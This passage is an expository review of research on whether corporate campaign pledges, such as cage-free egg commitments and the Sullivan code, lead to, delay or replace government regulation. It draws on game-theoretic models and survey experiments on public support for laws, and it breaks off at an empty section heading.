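# Do Corporate Campaign Victories Lead to Government Regulation or Replace It?

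## What corporate campaigns win and how a law can follow

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a company, rather than on a government, to change what the company does. Campaigners may boycott a firm, protest outside its shops, criticise its executives in the press or file motions at its shareholder meetings. When they win, the company usually pledges publicly to do more than the law requires. For example, restaurant chains have promised to buy eggs only from cage-free hens, and banks have promised to stop financing certain loggers and miners.

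More than 3,400 companies have made cage-free egg commitments, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The study reports that the cage-free share of hens rose from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe. The funder gives the campaigns much of the credit, though several American states also passed laws against cages in those years.

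Scholars disagree about how a pledge affects the chance of a later law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe two opposite ways the public might respond. Voters who see companies dealing with a problem may conclude that no law is needed, or the companies' change of practice may alert voters to a problem they had not thought of as a matter for law.

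### How a campaign works

Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, uses the term private politics for contests between activists and companies over company policy that take place outside government. His opening example is Greenpeace's 2000 campaign against Coca-Cola, which used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that warm the climate, in its drinks dispensers. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban HFCs. Instead, it published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap and asked people to paste it on Coke machines around the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola sponsored. The company promised to eliminate HFCs from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Games.

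Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduce a campaign of this kind to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activists make a demand, promise a reward if the company meets it and threaten a harm if the company refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the firm alone in future. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity or trouble recruiting students. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit under its present practices, π(x₁) for its profit under the practices demanded, r for the reward and h for the harm. A company that is open to persuasion concedes when

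π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

or, put differently, when the concession costs no more than the reward and the harm together. If the change would cost $10 million and the activists' praise is worth $1 million, the threatened damage has to come to at least $9 million. (Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the sums, and the model allows for them.)

Activists who understand this will raise the demand until the company is barely willing to accept it. A firm that concedes therefore ends up poorer than before the campaign and poorer than otherwise identical rivals, so it has a reason to want the same terms for everyone. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group, the bank's chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two banks on RAN's list, and urge them to follow.

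Activists choose targets they can easily harm. Baron recommends looking for consumer brands whose customers can easily switch. Shell was close to ideal in 1995, when Greenpeace objected to its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform. Drivers could simply use another petrol station, and Shell dropped the plan after sales at its German stations fell by 20 to 30%. If a company sells little to the public, activists can put pressure on its customers instead. RAN wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forest, and it first won over Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, which sold products made from such timber. Baron and Diermeier reserve "corporate campaign" for direct pressure and call pressure through customers a "market campaign", but in ordinary use the first term covers both.

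Campaigners target companies, even though a law would bind every firm at once, mostly because they expect to lose in the legislature or to wait too long. Michael Brune, then head of RAN, said that "companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were". The Sierra Club, another environmental group, turned to car buyers after it failed to get higher fuel-economy standards through the Senate. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) recounts how the United States and Britain kept vetoing international sanctions against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, and activists responded by pressing investors and firms to withdraw on their own. Market concentration can also help campaigners. Coefficient Giving notes that the four largest American food retailers raised their share of the market from 13% in 1990 to 33%, so a handful of promises can now shift a large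 volume of purchases.

### What can come after a pledge

After a corporate campaign succeeds, the outcome most campaigners would most welcome is codification, in which lawmakers write all or part of a pledge or private standard into binding law. In the 1970s Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, drew up a code of fair employment for American companies in South Africa. Seidman concludes that companies would not have adopted it without organised pressure from the anti-apartheid movement. The U.S. Congress then passed the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, which required every American employer of more than 25 people in South Africa to implement a code of conduct. The Act's provisions on desegregated workplaces, equal pay and the promotion of black employees into supervisory and technical jobs closely follow Sullivan's text, which appears in The Christian Science Monitor's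 *The Sullivan Principles*.

Substitution occurs when a pledge replaces a law that would otherwise have passed. The American chocolate industry is a plausible example. In 2001, after press reports of child slavery on West African cocoa farms, the House of Representatives voted to fund a federal label for chocolate made without it. No senator introduced a companion bill, "in part because" the industry had meanwhile negotiated a voluntary protocol, according to *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production* (Salaam-Blyther, Hanrahan and Cook, 2005), a report for Congress.

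A pledge may also delay a law without stopping it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, may be an example. American firms launched it in 1988, and Congress did not overhaul the country's main chemicals law until 2016.

Sometimes a law follows a pledge for reasons that have little to do with it. Congress ordered a national phase-down of HFCs in 2020, two decades after Coca-Cola's promise about its drinks machines, but the 2016 international agreement to cut the gases is a much more likely cause.

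Lawmakers may also act against the pledge itself. From 2006 the major soy traders in Brazil, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, refused to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. Farmers objected that national law allowed them to clear 20% of their holdings, while the traders' moratorium allowed none. Soy-growing states took away the tax benefits of participating companies, and the major traders withdrew in January 2026. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, reports that in August the court upheld the states' laws while also finding the moratorium constitutional, so companies could still make the pledge but could lose tax benefits for it.

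### The counterfactual problem

Sorting a real case into one of these classes requires knowing what would have happened without the pledge, which nobody can observe. A law that follows a pledge might have passed anyway, and if no law follows, one might never have been likely.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) opens with cases with varied outcomes. Citigroup and Shell gave in, and by the paper's account no government had to intervene. Years of boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary change, and India effectively banned the promotions in 2003. San Francisco's legislators acted before activists did, restricting free toys with unhealthy children's meals in 2010. Baron describes a case that produced neither a pledge nor a law. In 1982 Operation PUSH, Jesse Jackson's civil rights organisation, threatened to boycott the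 brewer Anheuser-Busch. Jackson wanted the company to place 15% of its deposits and purchases with black-owned firms. The brewer publicised its existing minority programmes, held out and won.

| | A law followed | No law followed |
|---|---|---|
| Company made a pledge | Sullivan's code, then the 1986 Act. Proves that the pledge did not rule out a law. Cannot prove that the pledge caused the law or left its timing unchanged. | Citigroup's lending policy; the cocoa protocol. Proves that a pledge is not enough to produce a law. Cannot prove substitution unless a law was on its way. |
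| Company made no pledge | Infant formula in India; toys with meals in San Francisco. Proves that a law does not need a pledge before it. Cannot prove that a pledge would have stopped the law. | Operation PUSH against Anheuser-Busch. Proves that a company's refusal is not enough to produce a law. Cannot prove that a pledge would have made no difference. |

Counting the cases in each cell does not solve the problem, because the issues that attract pledges differ from those that do not. In an imaginary set of 200 issues, half are prominent and half are obscure. Campaigners win pledges on 80 of the 100 prominent issues. A law follows on 40 of those 80, or 50%, and on 14 of the other 20, or 70%. Campaigners win pledges on 20 of the 100 obscure issues. A law follows on one of those 20, or 5%, and on eight of the other 80, or 10%. So within each group a pledge makes a law less likely. Across both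 groups, however, laws follow on 41 of the 100 issues with pledges but only 22 of the 100 without. An observer who had only these totals would conclude that pledges nearly double the chance of a law.

The bias can also run the other way. Campaigners often go to companies because the legislature is blocked. Pledges then become common on issues where no law was coming, which makes it look as though the pledges prevented the laws.

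It is also uncertain whether campaigns cause the corporate behaviour that follows them. For *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) collected 9,917 public stances that 836 large American companies took between 2008 and 2025 on matters such as climate change, race and abortion. They found no evidence that firms took more stances after campaigns against them or their sector. Firms spoke when news coverage and internet searches on the issue peaked. A stance is looser than a pledge, and Seidman's history of the Sullivan code is good evidence that a campaign can force a company to act. But most of the stances announced changes in the company's own practices, so public attention is a plausible common cause of many pledges and many laws.

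The known cases are also a skewed sample. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. He also warns against judging the force of private politics by the number of campaigns, since many firms change their policies early to avoid becoming targets. He compares this to the presidential veto, which shapes many bills that no president ever has to veto. The cutoff date also matters. Brent Spar looks like a victory without a law if one stops counting in 1995, but in 1998 the governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to a general ban on dumping such installations at sea.

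The details of a case give better evidence. A speech printed in the Congressional Record (2002) describes the House vote that preceded the cocoa protocol as lopsided and bipartisan, which makes substitution more believable there than for Citigroup, where no comparable bill was moving. But the House had approved only $250,000 to develop a label, and the Senate had yet to act, so any law the protocol displaced was modest. The match between the Sullivan code's text and the Act's is strong evidence that Congress borrowed the code's provisions. It is much weaker evidence that the Act depended on them, because the Act also banned new investment in South Africa, and the movement demanding that ban had grown up alongside the code.

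### Pledges under pressure and pledges to avoid a law

Much of the research on pledges and laws is about self-regulation rather than campaign victories. Self-regulation is a broader term for limits that a firm or an industry places on itself, whether or not it is under pressure. Some firms regulate themselves to avoid being targeted by activists, a practice that Baron attributes in a later paper, *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, to the spread of campaigns through supply chains. Others do it to discourage lawmakers from regulating them.

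The motive for a promise affects what it contains. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists push for the most that the company will accept, whereas an industry that writes its own programme to avoid a law has every reason to offer the least that will satisfy legislators. Industries also have the most reason to volunteer when a binding rule looks likely, while campaigners often turn to companies when passing one looks hopeless. Studies of industry programmes should therefore show more displaced laws, because more laws were likely to pass in the first place, and their results do not carry over directly to a promise that activists won while the legislature was deadlocked.

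The same corporate promise can be used to seek a binding rule and to resist stronger demands. In 1985 Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that Sullivan wanted to make his code of conduct for companies in South Africa mandatory, while the companies that had signed it were gaining a way to counter public calls for them to leave the country.

A firm forestalls a law when it acts voluntarily to prevent or delay it. Academic writers often call this "preempting" the law, as in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018), a study of whether modest voluntary programmes reduce the demand for strict rules. In American law, however, preemption means that a national law cancels state laws on the same matter, and "federal override" is a plainer name for that. Egg producers forestall a law if they promise to give up cages and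 a state legislature drops its bill as a result. A federal override would require Congress to pass a statute voiding every state's cage laws.

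## Why firms make pledges to forestall a law

Even a popular law needs people to draft a bill, pay lobbyists, fill hearings and keep attention on the issue, perhaps for years. A company that wants to avoid the law only has to offer enough that fighting for one is no longer worth the effort, even if some people who would like a law remain unsatisfied.

### The smallest pledge that will do

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, formally modelled how firms can use self-regulation to forestall a law. Firms first decide how far to restrain themselves, and citizens then see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising for a law. The model adapts the theory of market entry, in which an established company deters a newcomer by making the market less profitable. In this version, firms deter citizens from entering politics by making them better off.

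A constructed example shows how little a firm may need to offer. Suppose a law would deliver 10 units of protection, such as cleaner air. Organising costs citizens the equivalent of 4 units, and if they organise, the law passes with probability p. The firms' pledge delivers v units and stays in force if the law fails. Citizens who stay at home get v. Citizens who organise can expect

10p + (1 − p)v − 4

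which is more than v only if p(10 − v) is more than 4. The smallest pledge that keeps them at home is therefore

v* = 10 − 4/p

If the law is certain to pass once citizens organise (p = 1), firms must offer a pledge of 6. If it has an even chance (p = 0.5), they need offer only 2. At p = 0.4 they need offer nothing, because citizens would gain nothing by organising even without a pledge. Firms can therefore forestall a weaker legal threat with a weaker pledge. They need a stronger pledge when organising costs less. If the cost falls from 4 to 2, the pledge needed at p = 0.5 rises from 2 to 6.

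Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that a pledge of this kind can leave both sides better off, as it does in the example at even odds. Without a pledge, citizens would organise and could expect 5 units of protection less the cost of 4, for a net gain of 1. The pledge gives them 2. If each unit of protection costs the firms 1, the pledge costs them 2 instead of an expected 5. Together the two sides save 4, the cost of the political fight. At p = 1, the firms keep the whole saving, and citizens end up with 6 either way.

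This result holds only if the people who would pay for the campaign are also the people the law would protect. Hens in cages and children on cocoa farms pay none of the cost of organising. A campaign with even odds of winning a law would give them 5 units on average, while the pledge gives them 2. The same is true of citizens who would have benefited from the law without joining the campaign.

The model also assumes that citizens can tell what a pledge is worth. If they think a pledge worth 2 units is worth 6, firms can use that pledge to stop a law that was otherwise certain to pass. Malhotra and colleagues tested how voters, activists and officials respond to modest pledges.

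Maxwell and colleagues studied firms' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of a law. They found that growth in membership led firms to cut their releases. This supports half of the theory, that firms restrain themselves when citizens could easily organise, but it does not show that the cuts kept any law from passing. Growing membership could also worry firms because conservationists can boycott and sue as well as lobby.

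The example assumes that firms act together, which is difficult in real industries. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, point out that forestalling a law is a public good for the industry, because every firm escapes the law, including those that pledged nothing. Each firm would prefer to leave the pledging to others, so an industry may fail to make a pledge that would have benefited all its members.

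If p is below 0.4 in the example, the firms have no reason to make a pledge to forestall the law. A pledge on such an issue must have another cause, such as a threatened boycott, and cannot have displaced a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises a similar possibility about schemes in which governments give firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Lyon suggests that governments may resort to these schemes when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation.

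### When the votes are missing

In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, Baron (2014) ties the threat of a law to who can block a bill in the legislature. Some existing practices are safe from any new law because, whichever way a bill would move them, some group whose votes it needs would object. Political scientists call the range of such practices the gridlock interval.

An industry can avoid a strict law by voluntarily adopting a milder standard. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, for example, a bill might need the votes of both a cautious group of legislators, whose ideal is 3, and a stricter group, whose ideal is 7. If the industry operates at 0, the cautious group will accept anything up to 6, which is as far above its ideal as 0 is below it. A committee chair who wants the toughest possible law can therefore pass one just short of 6. But if the industry moves to 3 on its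 own, the cautious group has what it wants and will block anything stricter. In Baron's model, firms regulate themselves only up to the edge of the gridlock interval, the range (here 3 to 7) in which legislators cannot agree on a change.

Activists can push a firm past the edge of the gridlock interval. If a campaign moves the industry from 3 to 5, the extra two units displace no legislation, since no bill could have passed from 3 either. On these assumptions, a single pledge can partly replace a law and partly add to what any law would have required. Campaigns that begin because a legislature is deadlocked therefore displace no legislation with the gains they win inside the gridlock interval.

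Firms in the model can also lobby, which they treat as a substitute for self-regulation. Activists can make lobbying more expensive by drawing the attention of voters in the districts of legislators with deciding votes. Firms then lobby less and self-regulate more.

The assumption that legislators' positions stay fixed is doubtful. If the cautious group sees the industry operate comfortably at 5, it may decide that 5 is affordable and stop objecting to a law at that level.

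### What a firm gains by waiting

Firms can put off a pledge, and governments can put off a law. Egorov and Harstad, whose article reached its final form in 2017, therefore let each player act at any moment. A detailed 2015 version sets out the moves and payoffs:

- The firm can regulate itself, at a cost of c a year.
- The regulator can impose a rule, which costs the firm c + k a year, where k stands for red tape. The regulator values a year of self-regulation at s and a year under its own rule at s − q, where q is the cost of administering it.
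- The activists gain b a year from either kind of regulation. They can impose neither, but they can start a boycott and call it off.

Either kind of regulation is permanent and ends the game. All three players discount the future at rate r, so delay hurts the regulator and the activists and helps the firm.

Take the firm and the regulator alone. If the firm were sure to act soon, the regulator would wait and save q. If the regulator were sure to wait, the firm would do nothing. The only stable outcome is one in which each side keeps the other guessing. Let γ be the rate at which the regulator acts (roughly, the chance that it acts in a given year) and φ the rate at which the firm does. The firm is indifferent between pledging now and risking a rule when

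c = γ(c + k)/(γ + r)

and the regulator is indifferent between acting now and hoping for a pledge when

s − q = φs/(φ + r)

Solving these gives γ = rc/k and φ = r(s − q)/q.

Suppose that r is 5%, c is 10, k is 5, s is 10 and q is 2. Then γ is 0.10 and φ is 0.20, so some kind of regulation arrives after three years and four months on average, and in one case out of three it is a public rule. If the firm could not bind itself, the regulator would act on the first day, so the possibility of a pledge delays protection by more than three years on average.

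The firm gets the whole benefit. It does as well as if it had paid 10 a year from the start, instead of the 15 an immediate rule would have cost. The regulator does no better than if it had acted at once, because the delay cancels the savings it hoped for. The activists lose about 14% of the value of immediate protection.

Oddly, a higher administrative cost makes a public rule more likely. If q rises from 2 to 5, φ falls to 0.05, the average wait doubles to six years and eight months, and two cases in three end in a public rule. A regulator that finds rules expensive is more willing to wait for a pledge, so the firm can delay longer and the regulator more often has to act in the end. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, by contrast, a high cost of political action prevents any law, because citizens can give up. Egorov and Harstad's regulator always prefers a rule to nothing and can always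 impose one later, so their model suits an agency with standing powers better than a legislature that may take up an issue once in a decade.

#### Why an active regulator reverses the results

In the version of the model without a regulator, the activists can boycott the firm. The boycott costs them e a year and costs the firm more than self-regulation would. Each side hopes the other will give up first, which economists call a war of attrition. The activists will continue only if the firm is likely enough to concede, which requires a concession rate of at least re/b. Egorov and Harstad illustrate this with the Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Citigroup. By their account, the network was almost ready to stop when Citigroup's dealings with Enron, the failed energy company, damaged the bank's reputation and gave it more reason to settle.

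When there is no regulator, boycotts make self-regulation more likely, and private politics helps activists and harms firms. These effects are relative to a world in which a firm cannot credibly commit to regulating itself. Nobody would boycott such a firm, because it could not concede, so it would carry on as before.

With an active regulator the results reverse. The firm now regulates itself just often enough to keep the regulator waiting, and in the example that rate is 0.20 whether or not a boycott is under way. Activists will pay for a boycott only if it brings regulation sooner, so the extra chance has to come from the regulator. Its rate during a boycott is

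γ₁ = r[c/k + (e/b)(c/k + s/q)]

If a year of boycott hurts the activists half as much as a year of protection benefits them, the rate of public regulation rises from 0.10 to 0.275, so boycotts now make a law more likely. Private politics helps the firm, which gains time and avoids red tape, but harms the activists, who would otherwise have had a rule immediately.

The result about boycotts is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the model connects a boycott to the regulator's decision. The regulator does not mind boycotts and has no contact with the activists. It regulates at a higher rate during a boycott only because otherwise nobody would boycott. Egorov and Harstad acknowledge another equilibrium, in which the regulator does nothing during the boycott and the firm concedes faster instead.

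The result about delay is more robust. It assumes that the regulator prefers a pledge to a rule and cannot commit to a date for acting. If legislators could credibly promise to act in six months, the firm would have no reason to hold out longer.

#### The United States and Europe

In the model, boycotts are rarer and shorter when the regulator is more active. Egorov and Harstad therefore expect activism and public regulation to be common in different places. They consider their predictions consistent with the United States having more activism and self-regulation and Europe having more public regulation.

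*Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018) attributes the difference to competition. It argues that customers can easily leave a firm with many close rivals, so a boycott takes little effort from activists and hurts the company. American firms more often face such rivals because their home market is large. The paper argues that competition also explains exceptions such as American air travel, where four airlines dominate and boycotts rarely gain much support.

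This explanation is doubtful. Gutierrez and Philippon, in *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets*, find that American markets were more competitive until the 1990s but that European markets now have lower concentration and excess profits. If competition drove boycotts, Europe should by now be catching up in boycotts. The 2015 version of the model also gives the reverse result for a boycott already under way, which is less likely to succeed if it costs the activists little or the firm a lot. A firm that is losing a lot will hold out only if it expects the activists to quit soon, so in equilibrium they do quit sooner.

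### When a pledge invites a law

In all these models, the firm would like best to have no law. But some firms want one because it would hurt their competitors more than it would hurt them. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" and mentioned regulation as one way to do it.

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a firm that wants a law can help bring it about by acting voluntarily. In the model, two firms can each use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one, and the leading firm can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. The government wants to require the clean technology if compliance is cheap, but only the firms know the cost, and the government initially expects it to be high.

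In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, put here in dollars, no customer would pay more than $8 for the product, and the clean technology adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rival's. In the table below, 100 is each firm's profit when both use the dirty technology. The last row adds a case that is not Denicolò's, in which the rival can comply as cheaply as the leader.

| Who uses the clean technology | Leading firm's profit | Rival's profit |
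|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 100 | 100 |
| The leading firm only | 56 | 127 |
| Both, at $1 for the leader and $3 for the rival | 127 | 14 |
| Both, at $1 each | 77 | 77 |

A law would raise the leader's profit from 100 to 127, even though it would also raise the leader's costs. The leader would therefore tell the government that compliance was cheap whether or not that was true, so the government would have no reason to believe the claim.

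Adopting the clean technology early is more convincing. If the technology costs the leader nothing extra, adopting it early doesn't reduce the leader's profit, and the law that follows raises that profit to 156. If it costs $1 extra, the leader gives up 44 in profit in the period before the law to gain 27 in the period after. This is worthwhile only if the later period counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the earlier one. Below that figure, only a firm with low costs adopts early, so the government can infer that compliance is cheap and pass the law.

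Above that figure, firms with high costs sometimes adopt early as well. The government may then pass a law that does more harm than good. Denicolò compares this with Lyon and Maxwell's 2003 finding that voluntary action to forestall a law does not always benefit society.

The leader's gain depends on a large advantage over its rival. If the rival could comply for $1.50, a law would cut the leader's profit to 88 and the leader would oppose it. A firm without this advantage can still gain from a law that keeps out new competitors. In a second example, a monopolist faces a newcomer who would enter the market only if no law passed. The monopolist prefers the law as long as it adds less to the cost of each unit than a third of the highest price any customer would pay, or about $2.67 here.

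A more serious doubt concerns the model's assumption that the government is benevolent and lacks only information. In Baron's model, everyone knows the costs, but there aren't enough votes to pass a law. A pledge that shows compliance is cheap can lead to a law only if uncertainty about the cost was holding the law up.

Denicolò offers two cases. In 1992 California's air regulator adopted petrol standards that refiners expected to be expensive. The industry association opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. It had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the new standard on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s DuPont, which made ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), broke with an alliance of producers and lobbied for tighter controls. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power when the controls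 came. Both cases are good evidence that some firms seek rules that burden their rivals, but weaker evidence for signalling, because the regulators might have acted without the firms' demonstration.

#### How a campaign can change a firm's interest

Once activists have made a firm change, it may want a law even if it has no technical advantage. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists target firms one at a time so that each will later support regulation it would once have opposed.

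In the table, a firm with no advantage over its rival would at first oppose a law, which would cut its profit from 100 to 77. If a campaign forces only that firm to adopt the clean technology, its profit falls to 56, and the same law would then raise it by 21. The rival's profit rises from 100 to 127, and the law would cut it by 50, so the campaign also gives the rival a stronger reason to oppose the law. Egg producers that have paid to remove their cages are in a similar position to the first firm.

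This works only if the pledge is hard to abandon. A firm that can return to the dirty technology will compare the law's 77 with the old 100 and oppose the law as before. Egorov and Harstad assume that self-regulation is permanent, but in their own example, Nestlé occasionally made minor concessions over infant formula and then went back on them. Companies that have bought equipment or signed long contracts are therefore more likely to support a law than companies that have only issued a statement.

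An industry's pledges can be weak even when some of its members could cheaply exceed them. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, considers a company with low compliance costs that would prefer to have no law. If it does as little as the rest of the industry, it reduces the risk of a law somewhat and can still expect flexible treatment if one passes. If it does much more, it reduces the risk further but reveals that its costs are low, and regulators may then enforce any law strictly against it.

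The order of events is not enough to identify which of these motives was at work. American firms exceeded existing standards before Congress passed the appliance efficiency law of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. They may have been signalling that compliance was cheap, trying and failing to forestall the laws, or preparing for laws they saw coming. They may also have won weaker laws than they would otherwise have faced. Their lobbying is better evidence of motive, because a firm that asks for a binding rule, as Arco did, is unlikely to have made its voluntary changes to avoid one.

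## How pledges change support for a law among voters, activists and officials

A pledge meant to forestall a law works only if voters, activists and officials hear of it and then want the law less. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether pledges reduce support for a law. A random selection of respondents reads about a pledge and the rest do not. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference in their support for a law must come from the pledge. Researchers can't be as sure of the cause when they study real cases. But respondents in these experiments react only to a paragraph of text, and their answers have no consequences for them.

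These results also matter to corporate lawyers. *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (Kovvali, 2023) describes a long debate about whether companies should serve any goal besides shareholders' returns. Defenders of the traditional view, that companies should focus on those returns and leave everything else to government, now warn that reforming companies from within could hinder more effective regulation.

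### Promises by a whole industry

Malhotra and colleagues surveyed activists, ordinary adults and officials, all of whom might press for an environmental law. The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation society, and 1,722 people who had signed petitions. The other samples were 1,708 ordinary adults and two groups of officials, one of 923 and one of 608.

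Survey respondents said whether the government should impose a strict rule on each of six environmental issues, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. They could answer yes, no or don't know, and the researchers scored each group's overall support for the rules from 0 to 100. Some respondents first read about an imaginary voluntary programme that went beyond existing law but stopped well short of the rule. The researchers varied the share of the industry that joined the programme (its breadth) and how far each member went beyond the law (its depth).

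In a question about genetically modified food, the possible law was a ban, and the voluntary programme was a promise by all food companies to label such food. Depth here meant how soon the labels would start, which was 2014 in the deep version and 2020 in the shallow one.

The Audubon affiliates responded as follows.

| Voluntary programme | Support for the strict rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | |
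| All firms join, deep | 49 | −20 |
| All firms join, shallow | 55 | −14 |
| Half the firms join | 66 to 67 | −2 to −3 |

Modest programmes also reduced support among ordinary adults and officials, and again the effect was strongest when every company took part.

The share of firms that joined a programme mattered much more than how deep the programme was. If all firms joined, a deep programme lowered support for the rule by only 6 points more than a shallow one. Raising membership from half the industry to all of it lowered support by 11 to 18 points. The affiliates can't simply have been adding up the environmental benefit, because a deep programme with half the firms would then have lowered support by about 10 points. They may have thought that the firms outside the programme were the worst offenders, that it was unfair to let them off, or that a programme with so many outsiders would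 collapse. The figures are consistent with all three explanations.

This gives an industry a reason to have every firm make an undemanding promise. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) draws the same conclusion from the American results and describes shallow but coordinated measures as the most efficient outcome for firms.

Corporate campaigns usually win over companies one at a time. Based on the Audubon figures, the early victories should reduce support for a law only slightly, because most of the industry has not yet signed. Support should fall mainly when the last large firms sign and the problem starts to look solved. Campaigners who want a law as well as pledges would therefore do better to ask for it while some prominent companies are still refusing.

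A fall of 14 points corresponds to about one affiliate in seven dropping their support for the rule while the others' answers stay the same. Nobody can tell from these answers how strongly people felt, or whether the supporters lost were casual ones or the organisers a campaign depends on.

Even so, the large effect among committed conservationists is striking, because the formal models assume that a pledge works by making people less willing to organise for a law, and Audubon affiliates are the sort of people who would do the organising. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), mentions evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. If shoppers don't reward firms for restraining themselves, avoiding regulation is a more plausible motive for pledges than attracting customers.

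### Whether people believe the pledge

The survey asked the American respondents to suppose that companies had agreed to the programmes, so the respondents had no reason to doubt them. But people may distrust the companies that make real pledges.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, used a Swiss referendum to study a law that people were actually debating. Campaign groups had proposed the Responsible Business Initiative, an amendment to the Swiss constitution. It would have made the United Nations' voluntary principles on business and human rights strict and binding (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer 2022, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*).

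The experiment had a nationally representative sample of 1,564 participants. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Information about corporate self-regulation lowered that share, but the drop was substantial only when the voluntary initiatives were credible.

Kolcava's 2022 article sets out a simple theory that explains why credibility would matter. Write L for the amount of self-regulation that citizens think is taking place. Their demand for a further unit of regulation, R, depends on two things:

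R = R(P(L), M(L))

The more citizens believe firms are already doing about a problem, the less good they expect extra regulation to do, because less of the problem is left to solve. They also expect further action to cost firms more, because firms have already made the cheap improvements. Both expectations reduce support for a law. How much citizens believe firms are doing depends on whether they trust the firms as well as on what the firms have promised.

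Suppose firms that emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant promise to cut 60. A citizen who fully believes them expects only 40 tonnes to be left for a law to deal with. A citizen who thinks they will make a quarter of the promised cut expects 85 tonnes to be left, and so has almost as much reason to want a law as before.

Of the two channels, the stronger is probably that a pledge weakens support by making a law look unnecessary. In *Voter perceptions and the politics of hidden costs*, Kolcava, Smith and Bernauer (2025) surveyed 24,003 people in twelve rich importing countries about rules that would make companies report on their supply chains. Respondents expected large benefits and fairly small costs, and the benefits affected their support more. If people think about other regulation in the same way, this channel should matter more than the other. But consumers don't easily see what reporting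 rules cost, and costs might matter more to them if the law banned a familiar product.

#### What happened in the referendum

In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported the initiative. It failed because a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons (the country's member states), and most cantons voted against it.

So companies' voluntary efforts did not remove majority support for the law. They may have reduced it, since the vote came in well below the 60% in the survey, but that gap has other good explanations. Opponents campaigned hard, and parliament had already prepared a weaker law that would take effect if the initiative failed, so a voter who wanted some regulation could vote no and still get it. Here a mild law displaced a strict one, and pledges may have played no part.

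Demand for a law has also lasted. Swiss campaigners have since launched a second initiative, and the government has answered with a counter-proposal. economiesuisse's *No special regulation for sustainability* (2025) opposes the new initiative on behalf of Swiss business, partly on the ground that such a plan has "already been democratically rejected".

 The cantons did reject the earlier plan, although most of the people who voted had supported it.

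#### Accusations of greenwashing

If a pledge reduces support for a law because people believe the pledge, critics might restore that support by discrediting it. Kolcava (2022) tested this in a polling-panel survey of 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Each respondent considered either plastic packaging in shops or greenhouse gas emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, a second read about the industry's voluntary measures, and a third read the same description followed by an accusation that the firms were greenwashing, or overstating what they did for the environment.

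The retailers' measures were modest. Supermarkets promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, equal to almost 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households.

The accusation lowered respondents' opinion of the firms. They thought self-regulation was less effective and were less likely to believe that profit and environmental protection were compatible. But their support for regulation changed only modestly. Kolcava concludes that short-run shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies in check.

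Pledges may do lasting damage to support for a law, which exposing them later doesn't undo. Or these particular pledges may have done little damage, leaving little for critics to reverse. The second explanation is plausible because most respondents already cared about the issues. Before the experiment, 88% named car emissions or plastic waste among the three most important environmental issues in Swiss politics, and people with settled views don't change them after reading one paragraph. On an obscure issue, both the pledge and the accusation might have more effect.

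Right-leaning respondents, whose existing views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely than others to respond by supporting regulation. Critics of a weak pledge may therefore win more support for a law by addressing people who trust business than by addressing their own supporters, most of whom already want one.

### Voluntary action with a law behind it

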